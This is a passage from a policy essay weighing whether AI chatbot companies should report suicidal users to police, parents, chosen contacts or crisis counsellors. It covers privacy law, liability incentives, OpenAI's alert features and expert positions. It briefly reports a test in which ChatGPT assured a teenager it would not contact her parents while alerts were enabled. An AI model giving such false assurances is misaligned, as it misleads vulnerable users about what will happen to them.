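A company must identify suicidal users before it can report them. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, Hanson argues that operators can do this only by analysing conversations heavily and retaining sensitive, health-related data. Oregon's new chatbot law covers "intent" to self-harm, which software has to infer because users seldom state it in standard words. Yet under Washington's My Health My Data Act, an inference about someone's mental state is itself protected health data, and the act tightly restricts what companies may do with it. Oregon's law may therefore push operators to create records that Washington's law discourages them from holding.

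Clinicians hold such records too, but under rules that mostly don't apply to chatbot companies. *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (Nunnelley, 2026) points out that clinicians deciding whether to report a patient also have duties to protect privacy, act in the patient's interest, meet a standard of care and obtain informed consent. Nunnelley, a law professor, does not reject a duty to report, but thinks that enacting it alone would address "only the tip of the regulatory iceberg". Chatbot users could then be reported, as patients can, without the confidentiality that patients otherwise have.

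Supporters of a reporting duty reply that rejecting it would not make conversations private again, because operators such as OpenAI and Anthropic already scan them for signs of suicidal intent. Hanson counts nearly a dozen states that require operators of companion chatbots to detect such signs and refer users to crisis services.

This fairly answers the complaint about scanning, but reporting a user requires much more than scanning messages. Software that triggers a helpline banner does not need the user's name or address, and the operator could delete the result at once. To make a report, the operator needs to know who and where the user is, and someone has to read the messages. The operator will also want to keep them in case it has to defend its decision. The police then hold a second record that the operator cannot erase. A duty to report could also make it hard to offer a chatbot whose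 operator cannot read the conversations. Lawmakers could reduce the loss of privacy by limiting what a report contains, setting a deadline for deletion and banning any other use of the data.

### What companies do when they fear a lawsuit

The best-known argument about legal risk comes from Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, writing in Transformer. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* develops it. Miers and Yeh argue that companies cannot reliably tell which users will harm themselves, since even specialists often can't. If a court may hold companies liable for any conversation later linked to a death, they will choose the responses that are easiest to defend. They will show the 988 number at any hint of distress, end the conversation or refuse to discuss mental health. Miers and Yeh think these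 responses can deepen shame and hopelessness, particularly in people who already know about crisis lines and came looking for something else.

Techdirt compares this with the early internet. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, an American court exposed an online service to more liability because it moderated what users posted. That made it legally safer not to moderate, until Congress passed Section 230, which protects services from most lawsuits over their users' posts. Techdirt warns that a chatbot company that tries to recognise suicidal users will likewise collect evidence against itself, while one that blocks the subject will not.

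Miers and Yeh focus mostly on liability for deaths and laws that require crisis referrals. They also warn against extending mandatory reporting to general-purpose chatbots, and their reasoning applies to such a requirement too. A company under a reporting duty could protect itself by reporting every doubtful case, and mistakes would mostly harm the user. It could also end the conversation before the user said anything that triggered the duty. Saltz and Leibowicz think that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself be harmful.

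So far there is limited evidence that companies are retreating in this way. A Techdirt article concedes that new legislation has not stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models, though it expects lawsuits to make them reconsider. It sees more danger for small companies such as Nomi, whose companion chatbots stay in character even when a user is in distress. Hanson notes that none of the new state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation, so a company that ends one does so by choice. But California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue, which gives companies a reason to be cautious.

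Techdirt also cites a survey to show what users could lose. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for more than a month. Thirty, or 3%, wrote without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One said Replika had "almost certainly" been the only thing that stopped them at least once. About 63% of the sample described at least one benefit, such as companionship or a change in how they behaved.

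Thirty unprompted statements of that kind deserve attention, but they can't show how many lives Replika saved. The researchers compared the thirty with the other participants but had no control group of people who did not use Replika, and nobody can check what the thirty would have done without it. The researchers recruited current users, so they missed anyone who had given up on the app, come to harm or died, and they warn about selection bias themselves. But they did not ask directly about suicide prevention, so other participants may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

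The survey also supports Techdirt's argument less strongly than Techdirt suggests. The researchers collected their data in late 2021, when Replika combined generated text with scripts written by clinical psychologists. It immediately referred users to a crisis line or similar service if they typed keywords about suicide. The thirty students therefore praised a product that already used the kind of automatic referral Techdirt criticises. The researchers also did not ask them how they would have felt about a report to the police.

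Techdirt describes the work as good enough for *Nature*, but it appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*. *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) confirms this and discloses funding from a Stanford AI institute. Techdirt stresses that the researchers came from Stanford, not Replika. 404 Media adds that Maples also runs an educational AI company.

Supporters of reporting can answer the wider argument with a safe harbour, which protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Miers and Yeh suggest something closer to Section 230, which largely protects services regardless of how well they moderate, so a copy of it for chatbots would protect negligent companies too. A safe harbour avoids this, but lawmakers would have to write the conditions, and accuracy would be a poor one. Hanson knows of no scalable, validated way to predict suicide outside clinical settings,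 and several states already demand "evidence-based methods" without explaining what would qualify. A prompt, documented review would be a more workable condition. The rule would also have to exclude companies whose chatbots simply refuse to discuss suicide, or refusal would remain the safest option.

### Who bears the danger of a police visit

One of the questions Trans Lifeline's callers ask most is "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?" The hotline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains why the answer is generally no. Even when a caller is suicidal, the hotline calls the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to someone else, or if child-abuse laws require it.

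Trans Lifeline objects to active rescue mainly because it can add to the pressures that make its callers suicidal. Officers may mistreat them. A visit can reveal a young person's gender identity to a hostile family, and some young people have lost their homes as a result. An ambulance or hospital bill can push a poor caller into debt, and in some places a history of involuntary commitment makes it harder to get gender-affirming treatment. Trans Lifeline's *Crisis Hotlines & Transgender Callers* (2023) adds the risk of deportation for undocumented callers. The organisation also says that many people will not discuss even everyday matters until it has promised not to call anyone.

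Some of its figures should be read cautiously. The 2023 fact sheet states that 58% of trans people have reported mistreatment by police. Trans Lifeline's longer explanation limits a similar finding to people who had dealt with officers who knew or suspected they were trans. Over half of them said the officers had misgendered, harassed or assaulted them. In 2015 the organisation surveyed about 800 trans people. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of that group said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents reported contact with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. If that means a quarter of the whole sample, roughly five in six of those who had ever called a hotline had such contact, unless friends or relatives made many of the calls. The survey is better evidence that trans people fear calling hotlines than of how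 often hotlines send the police.

The concern extends beyond trans people. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that active rescue is often fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. Trans Lifeline makes the same point about people of colour, disabled people and poor people. A chatbot company usually doesn't know which of its users belong to these groups, so it couldn't exempt them even if the law allowed it to.

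Supporters of reporting reply that some of the same groups also face a higher risk of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz list transgender youth and American Indian and Alaska Native communities among them. If rescue works, exempting these groups from reporting would withhold it from people who need it most. Trans Lifeline believes it does better by keeping callers' trust, but it bases this on experience and does not compare outcomes.

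Helplines that refuse to call the police still give callers a person to talk to, which a chatbot does not. At Trans Lifeline, a trans person with similar experiences stays on the line and keeps talking, and Samaritans provides a trained volunteer. Their policies therefore do not justify leaving a suicidal person with only a chatbot. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* calls on the British government and the regulator Ofcom to make chatbots safer, noting that some have encouraged suicide and self-harm.

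Lawmakers might avoid the unequal burden by requiring reports to an ambulance service instead of the police. This may change little in the United States, where most 911 dispatchers will not send paramedics alone, according to Trans Lifeline's *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis*. A company would need to contact a crisis team that works without police directly, and the user's area would need to have one. Trans Lifeline's *Safe Hotlines* campaign also asks crisis lines to state their reporting policy before a caller starts talking. If chatbot companies did the same, users who fear the police could at least decide what to disclose, or name someone they would rather have come.

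## Alerting a parent, a chosen contact or a crisis counsellor

A middle position is that a company should tell somebody when a user seems close to suicide, but should not tell the police or any other public body by default. Its starting point is that someone who fears a police visit may still want a friend to know.

People who take this view accept much of the case for reporting and share the worry about what officers may do. They think a brother or a close friend is better placed to act, because he can phone, ask what is wrong and drive over, and he has no power to detain anyone. In OpenAI's announcement of its version for adults, Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, argued that naming a trusted person in advance can make it easier for people to reach real-world support "while preserving their choice and autonomy". The approach fails if the user has no trusted person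 to name or if the message never goes out.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI was already describing plans for trusted contacts in September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It launched the feature on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's help page and the announcement together give the following sequence:

1. An adult with a personal account opens the settings and names one other adult, with an email address and preferably a phone number. Business and education accounts don't have the feature.
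2. The named person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. The feature stays inactive until then. If the person declines or doesn't reply, OpenAI tells the user, who can ask somebody else.
3. When software flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
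4. Trained reviewers assess the conversation, with a target of under an hour. OpenAI promises that no conversation goes to them unless the user has received the warning.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, a message reaches the contact by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, without quoting the conversation.

The warning in the third step supports consent more than any other part of the design. Users agreed to the arrangement on a calmer day, and they now learn that their contact may be alerted and can call that person themselves. But users can remove a contact at any time, so the warning also gives someone determined to keep others away a chance to remove the contact before the reviewers finish.

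The message contains very little. The contact first reads that the user "may be going through a difficult time", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, and can then open further details to learn that the user discussed suicide. This protects the user's privacy, but it withholds what the contact would most need to know. A reviewer may have read that the user has chosen a date, but the contact can't tell from the message whether the danger is tonight or next month, or whether the reviewer misread the conversation.

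OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* sensibly advises the contact to ask plainly about suicide, listen without judgement or guilt, and offer to call a crisis line together with the user. If the user doesn't answer, the contact can try to reach them another way or ask somebody else to check on them. If the user has a plan or can't stay safe, the contact should call the local emergency services.

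The police may still come, but a friend, rather than a company reviewer, decides whether to call them. The friend probably knows the person's address and whether officers at the door would terrify them, but has not read the conversation. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe. That is fair to volunteers, but it means that nobody in the process has taken on that responsibility. OpenAI states that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service, and each account has only one contact, who may be asleep or on a plane when the message arrives.

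### Who is likely to name someone

There is some evidence that people at risk want this option. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, runs peer support groups for people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members told her team that they would like to choose a contact while thinking clearly, for times when the thoughts became overwhelming, NPR reported. Whiteside tried the feature and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone very upset.

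Her group members already know that talking to people helps them. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone. Many people who are seriously considering suicide believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Asking them to name a friend who would receive a worrying message conflicts with that belief. Lockman added that a clinician would help a patient choose someone, which a chatbot can't replicate.

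Rottenberg, who meant to tell nobody, belonged to the second group. It seems unlikely that she would have named her mother in the settings that autumn, though she might have done so a year earlier if the app had asked when she signed up. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when a user shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress in a text conversation. In September 2026 the feature did not work in voice conversations.

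No public data show whether Trusted Contact works. OpenAI has not published how many users have enrolled, how many alerts it has sent or what share were false alarms, and there is no outcome study. The company could publish enrolment and alert totals without identifying anyone. Figures on how often the contact reached the user, and how often the user removed the contact afterwards, would be even more useful.

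### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts for parents of teenagers earlier, in September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts. If software then detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the case for signs of "acute distress". If the team finds them, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company said it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, but preferred that to staying silent. Parents don't see the conversations by default.

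OpenAI has since extended the alerts beyond suicide. Its *Why teens deserve access safe AI* added cases where the company has deactivated a linked teenager's account over violent threats. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), which announced a version with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17, added eating disorders.

OpenAI has been less clear about what happens when no parent answers. In September 2025, *Teen safety freedom and privacy* promised that the company would try to contact the parents of under-18s with suicidal ideation and, if it could not reach them, would "contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". Within weeks, the company said only that it was working out when it would contact the authorities. The August 2026 announcement describes "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations" for parents and does not mention the authorities. A teenager or parent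 could not tell from these documents whether the procedure now includes contacting the police.

Common Sense Media tested the alerts with explicit messages in November 2025. Warnings took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive, and some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The article also quotes a source who doubts that OpenAI has hired enough people to review every troubling chat properly.

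The most detailed test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and wrote as one of four invented teenagers: one suicidal, one who self-harmed and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit disclosures, but none produced an alert.

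The institute also ran hundreds of prompts over several weeks on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Before the August launch, one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, the other produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is.

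That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the test supports. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and the institute found that some of its new accounts had not been linked that long. Others had, so the delay can't explain every missing alert. But the new accounts were on the free tier, while the two that produced alerts were paid, and only about a quarter of the new accounts played the suicidal teenager. Because the accounts differed in several ways, the safer conclusion is that an explicit first disclosure can fail to trigger an alert, for reasons outsiders can't yet identify.

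Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test run from a single account, and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The two alerts can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because psychiatrists had judged in advance that only 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, and a parent who has received one alert about suicide doesn't need a separate alert for each of those. It matters more that OpenAI never repeated an alert while the conversations went on, and that no alert gave the time of the message that triggered it. A parent could check in once, hear that everything was fine, and have no sign that the danger had returned.

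Faster alerts are possible. In the institute's separate tests of mental health apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. A call is also harder to overlook than an email. The institute acknowledges that these services are much smaller than ChatGPT.

Many teenagers are outside the parental alert system. Teenagers choose whether to link to a parent's account and can later unlink, although OpenAI then tells the parent. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points to the record of such controls on social media, where most families have gained little because the tools are poorly understood and seldom used. A teenager can also register as an adult. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, but it didn't move any of the accounts in one test to the teenage version. The testers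 had sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, saying outright that they were 13.

TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

### When home is the danger

The institute's suicidal character was a 14-year-old girl living with an abusive father. In one message, the testers warned that the father would react violently if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alerts on her accounts as failures too, although a prompt alert to her father might have been worse for her than no alert.

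An alert, like a police visit, can also reveal a teenager's sexuality or gender identity to hostile parents. Even if the alert leaves out the conversation, the parents will ask what it was about.

OpenAI's announcement of parental alerts does not describe an exception for these cases. The teenager also cannot choose another adult through Trusted Contact, which is only for adults. Its help page directs younger users who want an alert to parental controls. An alert about a 17-year-old can therefore go only to a parent or guardian, while an 18-year-old may name anyone who agrees. Saltz and Leibowicz list two relevant unsettled questions: how to balance a teenager's privacy against parents' rights, and whether 13- and 17-year-olds should have identical protections.

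Reviewers could withhold an alert when a teenager describes abuse, but they would be relying on the word of one person they can't question. Teenagers would also soon learn that mentioning abuse stops the alert, and some would use this to keep worried, decent parents from finding out. Letting teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a teacher, avoids that problem, but a 14-year-old might name someone who means her harm. Limiting the choice to relatives and school employees would reduce this risk without removing it, and would require identity checks.

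A company should at least not mislead teenagers about what will happen. In one test on a 16-year-old's linked account, ChatGPT said it was nonjudgmental and would not contact the parents, even though parental notifications were on. A teenager in a dangerous home could rely on that assurance. The adult feature is more honest because it warns users before every review.

### Connecting the user to a counsellor

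A warm handoff connects the user with a trained crisis counsellor instead of alerting a parent or the police. Whiteside said in Psychiatric Times (2025) that chatbots should act less like therapists and more like "bridges", creating a sense of connection and then guiding people to human support.

Some crisis hotlines use an approach called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), in which ordinary people learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and take them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one person they consulted asked whether chatbots might play that role. It would be more modest than a therapist's role and wouldn't require a chatbot to predict who will die.

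The service would need to ask whether the user wants to talk to a person, find a counsellor who serves the user's country and speaks their language, and open a call or chat without making the user look up a number. With the user's permission, it could pass on a short summary so that they don't have to explain everything again. The chatbot should stay in the conversation until the counsellor answers, and offer another option if nobody does.

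In tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT named hotlines less often and asked fewer questions after the teenage version launched in August. On prompts about suicide and self-harm that psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Across all the mental health prompts that warranted a resource, nearly every reply before the launch contained a question, often about the user's immediate safety, but only 13% did afterwards. Without asking, a chatbot is poorly equipped to persuade users to seek help or to refer them to it. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage version may not be the cause of the decline.

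Staffing is the larger obstacle. If 1% of the roughly 1.2 million users a week in OpenAI's estimate accepted a handoff and each spoke to a counsellor for half an hour, the calls would take 6,000 hours a week. That is 150 people working full time with no breaks and no waiting between calls. If 10% accepted, it would take 1,500 people. A large AI company could afford to pay them, but finding and training counsellors to cover dozens of languages and work through the night would take longer than finding the money. Sending users to existing crisis lines without paying for more staff could leave other callers waiting.

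The evidence that warm handoffs work better than referrals is limited. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a study by Anand and Desai (2023) of a children's primary care clinic with mental health services on the same site. It found a correlation between the type of referral and whether patients engaged with those services. Introducing a teenager to a colleague in the same building is very different from transferring an anonymous adult in the middle of the night, and people who engage with a service may still die by suicide. The study is a reason to try warm handoffs with chatbots, but it doesn't show how much they would help.

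In March 2026, Partnership on AI held a workshop with more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and other groups. Participants saw the handoff to a human as "a core design problem that remains largely unsolved", but thought shared standards could bring quick progress. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026) notes that some users would rather talk to the AI than to a human, a difficulty that better software won't remove. Others avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hold.

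No major chatbot company has made a live pilot public. Until one runs, nobody knows what share of users would accept, and that share determines both the staffing needed and the benefit.

### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ most in when the user agrees and whom they leave out.

| | Chosen contact | Parental alert | Warm handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Given in advance, with a warning before each review | Given once, when the teenager links accounts | Given at the moment of the call |
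| Speed | Review target under an hour, plus the contact's response time | Under an hour to three days in the 2026 tests, or no alert | Minutes, if a counsellor is free |
| Who is left out | Anyone who names nobody | Teenagers with unlinked or adult accounts | Anyone who declines |
| Harm from a false alarm | An awkward call, or the loss of a secret | Anything from embarrassment to violence at home | Little for the user, but a counsellor is busy when another caller needs help |

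A warm handoff to a crisis counsellor seems to respect consent best and do the least harm when the system is wrong, so it makes sense to offer it first. If the user refuses, the company could then alert a chosen contact. Asking every adult to name a contact at sign-up, while letting them decline, would probably widen coverage more than any improvement in detection, because detecting a risk doesn't help if there is nobody to alert. For teenagers, the order should depend on whether home is safe. A counsellor can explore that with the teenager, but an automatic message to a parent gives no chance to do so.

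Companies can intervene too much even without involving the police. Leibowicz and Saltz (2026), in *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, ask how companies can recognise growing danger without intervening so much that they break trust or endanger the user. A friend who receives several mistaken alerts may ignore a real one, and a user who has had to explain the mistakes may remove the friend as a contact.

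The case for alerting a parent, a chosen contact or a crisis counsellor is weakest when an adult has named no contact, refuses to speak to a counsellor and writes that they will attempt suicide that night. Supporters must then either leave the person with a helpline number or accept a call to the emergency services as a last resort.

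## Where experts agree and where they divide

Experts in suicide prevention, medicine and AI agree on much of what a chatbot should do before the question of reporting a user arises. They haven't settled whether the company should call someone against the user's wishes, and most of their published recommendations don't mention it.

### The March 2026 workshop

More than 50 people attended the Partnership on AI workshop in New York on 5 and 6 March 2026. The participating organisations listed by Saltz and Leibowicz include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, the American Psychological Association, the advocacy group Mental Health America, Common Sense Media and the text-message counselling service Crisis Text Line. People who had been through suicidal crises or self-harm also took part. eMHIC's *Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health* describes two similar meetings about young people, one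 of which included Character.AI, Google and TikTok.

The New York participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for AI companies to measure their own chatbots against their own standards. They made a shared set of tests a near-term priority. They also wanted common best practices for before, during and after a crisis, and an independent body to hold sensitive conversation data so that researchers could study it without any one company controlling it. They called for better handoffs to human helpers, and for people with direct experience, such as at-risk teenagers, to help design the solutions.

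Saltz and Leibowicz describe research that could inform a benchmark. In a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues, four licensed mental health professionals defined five things a chatbot should do in a crisis: acknowledge the risk, express concern, encourage the person to seek help, name a specific resource and invite them to keep talking. Few of the six models tested consistently gave practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues applied the same list to an open-source model, which became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk, the opposite of good clinical practice.

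All five items concern what the chatbot writes, so a chatbot could score perfectly whether or not its company would ever contact a parent or the police. A benchmark like this could make replies safer, but it would not resolve the disagreement about reporting.

The workshop's silence on mandated reporting is weak evidence of what participants thought. OpenAI hosted the event at its offices, and the AI companies present would bear the costs of a reporting law. The organisers did not initially focus on enforcement or liability, and they left external oversight out of scope. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to anyone without consent, so outsiders can't tell whether clinicians and company staff disagreed. Some other participants also had interests, including Spring Health, a mental health company that had already published its own benchmark. Participants' agreement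 that companies shouldn't grade themselves is more persuasive because it runs against OpenAI's interests.

### Whether an AI should break a confidence

Saltz and Leibowicz raise but don't answer the question of whether an AI should breach confidentiality when a user is at imminent risk, as they say clinicians have a duty to do. They write that users expect privacy when discussing something as stigmatised as suicide, but that preventing suicide often requires sharing what a person has said.

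The question covers two cases, one where software contacts somebody without any human having read the conversation, and one where an employee reads it and decides. People could reasonably answer differently for each. Someone who trusts a trained reviewer to break a confidence may not want software to do it alone, even if the software is faster.

Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, published the week after the workshop, reports that participants discussed whether chatbots should escalate conversations "beyond providing links to crisis line resources", but it gives no conclusion. The organisation promised a standing advisory group and three to five best practices on points where participants agreed. Its June 2026 analysis sorted companies' current responses into six types and left key questions for the months ahead. It also warned that laws in different places may contradict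 one another or require things the evidence doesn't support.

Guidance was still incomplete in August. *Artificial Intelligence & Suicide Prevention* (2026), a presentation to suicide prevention leaders in the United States, said that technology was outpacing policy and that the leaders would have to make decisions while the guidance evolved.

### What professional bodies ask for

Three American organisations have made recommendations specific enough to compare. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) addresses companies, clinicians, lawmakers and the public. The Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, wrote the *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*. The American Medical Association sent letters to members of Congress, which Henry summarises in *AI chatbots and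 mental health*.

| | Crisis referral | Connection to a human helper | Alert to a parent or other contact | Report to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Immediate contact details for 988 and similar services | Tested "crisis escalation pathways", with no detail on who takes over | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The Jed Foundation | Yes, along with safety planning in the chat | Warm handoff to a service such as 988 or Crisis Text Line | One-tap cards to reach parents or counsellors | Not mentioned |
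| American Medical Association | A legal requirement for all chatbots | Not mentioned, though a chatbot could recommend medical care | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An organisation that doesn't mention reporting may still support it. The American Psychological Association's escalation pathways could include an alert to a friend or a call to emergency services, and Arthur Evans, the association's head, praised the idea behind Trusted Contact when OpenAI launched it. But the association also wants lawmakers to create a right to "mental privacy" covering data from which AI can infer someone's mental state, which could make detection and reporting harder, depending on the exceptions. It leaves researchers to determine the proper role of AI in crisis care and its "absolute limits".

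The Jed Foundation comes closest to asking for alerts to third parties, but its one-tap card seems to leave the decision with the young person. If home is unsafe, the foundation wants the chatbot to help the person tell another adult. It wants schools to refer worrying cases to counsellors rather than treat them as disciplinary matters. The letter's call for "required reporting of harms or violations to state authorities" appears in a passage on rules for AI in schools and youth programmes, and does not refer to mandated reporting of individual suicidal users.

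The American Medical Association wants Congress to require safeguards against unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information. That request doesn't rule out reporting users who express suicidal intent, because a law could authorise disclosure to emergency services.

The positions of three other bodies are harder to establish. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) gives the views of more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada, not the association's policy. At least 77% supported each of four measures: evidence-based standards for mental health apps, stronger privacy for those apps, age restrictions on chatbots, and clearance of therapy apps by the FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices. The announced results do not cover crisis referral, handoffs, third-party alerts or reports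 to authorities.

Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP), told Fox News that there were "critical gaps" in research on how AI affects suicide risk. She also criticised chatbots that pose as therapists for having no helpline for users at risk, which suggests that she favours crisis referral. AFSP's *2025-2026 Public policy priorities* groups its work under four headings: services and care, safety around lethal means, research and infrastructure, and disproportionately affected communities. Those headings don't show whether AFSP wants handoffs, third-party alerts or reports to authorities.

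Anthropic has a partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, and one chatbot reply collected by Saltz and Leibowicz refers the user to the association's website. These examples show that companies use the association for expertise and help, but not which of the four responses the association wants companies to adopt.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (Harris, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents recommendations from an advisory board at an American medical school, made up of people with personal experience of suicidal crises. The board asked for chatbots that offer support and resources and do not reinforce suicidal thoughts or plans. It also suggested a banner or link that users could see without having to mention suicide first. This would help someone who wants a phone number but is afraid of what the chatbot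 might do if they disclosed suicidal thoughts.

### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement over reporting depends on facts that people could in principle establish: whether the law requires human helpers to report, whether anyone can detect who is in danger, whether intervention helps, and whether people would stop confiding in chatbots that might report them.

The first question matters because many arguments for reporting start from the duties of human clinicians. The American Psychological Association describes licensed providers as "mandatory reporters of potential harm to self or others". FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* contrasts chatbots with doctors, who it says are bound by law and ethics to step in when a patient is in immediate danger. But a doctor might step in without telling an authority, by arranging urgent treatment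 or calling a relative. If that satisfies the law, a chatbot company with a duty to report would have a stricter obligation than a doctor. Statutes and court rulings can settle whether it does, even for people who disagree on other questions.

Experts use the word "detect" both for recognizing suicidal thoughts and for predicting whether a user will act on them, which is much harder. The American Medical Association wants chatbots to identify suicidal thoughts reliably, and users often state those thoughts outright. A rule based on imminent risk also requires the prediction. In its June analysis, Partnership on AI judged that any assessment has little power to predict suicide or self-harm in the real world. An expert can therefore trust software to decide when to show a helpline number and still doubt that it can decide who needs an ambulance.

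Some kinds of intervention may help more than others. The Jed Foundation recommends that chatbots send a caring message 24 to 72 hours after a crisis, because similar follow-up contact has reduced suicide attempts. That evidence supports staying in touch with people, but it has almost no bearing on whether sending a police officer to someone's door helps. Supporters of reporting need evidence about the response a report would produce, including what happens to people after the officer or ambulance leaves.

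Saltz and Leibowicz draw on the Goldberg-Huxley model, which describes the series of filters people pass through to reach psychiatric care. Someone has to recognise the distress, the person has to disclose it, a professional has to make a referral, and care has to be available. Fear of involuntary hospitalisation can stop a person from disclosing their distress, and so from getting any of the later help. Saltz and Leibowicz write that many users avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts for this reason.

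That makes it credible that a reporting law would stop some chatbot users from confiding, but it doesn't show how many. The law could save lives if many more people got effective help than stopped confiding, but it could lead to more deaths if the proportions were reversed. The American Psychological Association points out that some young people may rely on chatbots as their only private or psychologically safe outlet. If they stopped confiding in a chatbot, they might not tell anyone else.

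### What would remain in dispute

People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about reporting. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If a company reported a hundred such people and the response prevented half of those deaths, it would save about two lives. The other 98 people would have received a visit that did not save their lives, though it might have helped some and harmed others.

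The assumption that a response prevents half the deaths is only for illustration, and Litman was describing risk over years, so a rule limited to imminent danger might do better. But the example separates the factual dispute from the moral one. Even if better research corrected every number in it, people would still have to decide how much fear, debt or lost privacy people should accept to save two lives, and whether the answer changes when the people harmed belong to groups that police already treat badly.

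The facts also would not settle how much weight an adult's refusal should carry. Someone may believe a report would probably save a particular man and still think he had a right to refuse it. Many people who would respect his refusal would overrule the same refusal from a 13-year-old.

Experts also disagree about what to do while the facts remain uncertain. After the workshop, Partnership on AI argued that companies must act on incomplete evidence because waiting for conclusive proof would let harm accumulate. Someone most worried about deaths that reporting might have prevented may apply the same reasoning to a reporting law, while someone most worried about harmful police visits will want proof of benefit first. The argument for acting early seems stronger for experiments than for laws, because a company could stop a harmful trial of live handoffs within a day, but a legislature might take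 years to repeal a reporting duty.

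## Are therapists, teachers and crisis lines required to report?

Human professionals usually don't have to report an adult who is a danger only to himself, though people who want chatbot companies to report suicidal users often argue that they do. A therapist in California must take reasonable care to prevent a patient's suicide, but can often do so without telling the police or the family. A doctor in England should usually accept a mentally capable adult's refusal to let anyone else know. New Jersey and New York do require clinicians to report some suicidal patients, mainly so that officials can check whether those patients may legally own guns.

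The phrase "mandated reporter" doesn't distinguish between being required to report a patient, being allowed to, and having a duty to protect him. A therapist's duty to protect applies to everything she does in response to a patient's suicide risk. She may be negligent if she fails to phone the patient's wife, ask about a suicide plan or offer an earlier appointment when a competent colleague would have done so.

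*Depression and Suicidality in Multiple Sclerosis* (Kalb, Feinstein and colleagues, 2019), a review for clinicians, points out that no US federal law requires anyone to report the suicide risk of an adult who can make their own decisions. Clinicians' obligations come from state law, professional ethics codes and workplace protocols, which can be stricter than the law. Under a Cleveland Clinic protocol, staff stay with a suicidal patient and complete a form for involuntary transport to the emergency department by ambulance or police. A clinician under such a protocol may honestly tell patients that she has to report them, although the requirement comes from her employer.

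### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

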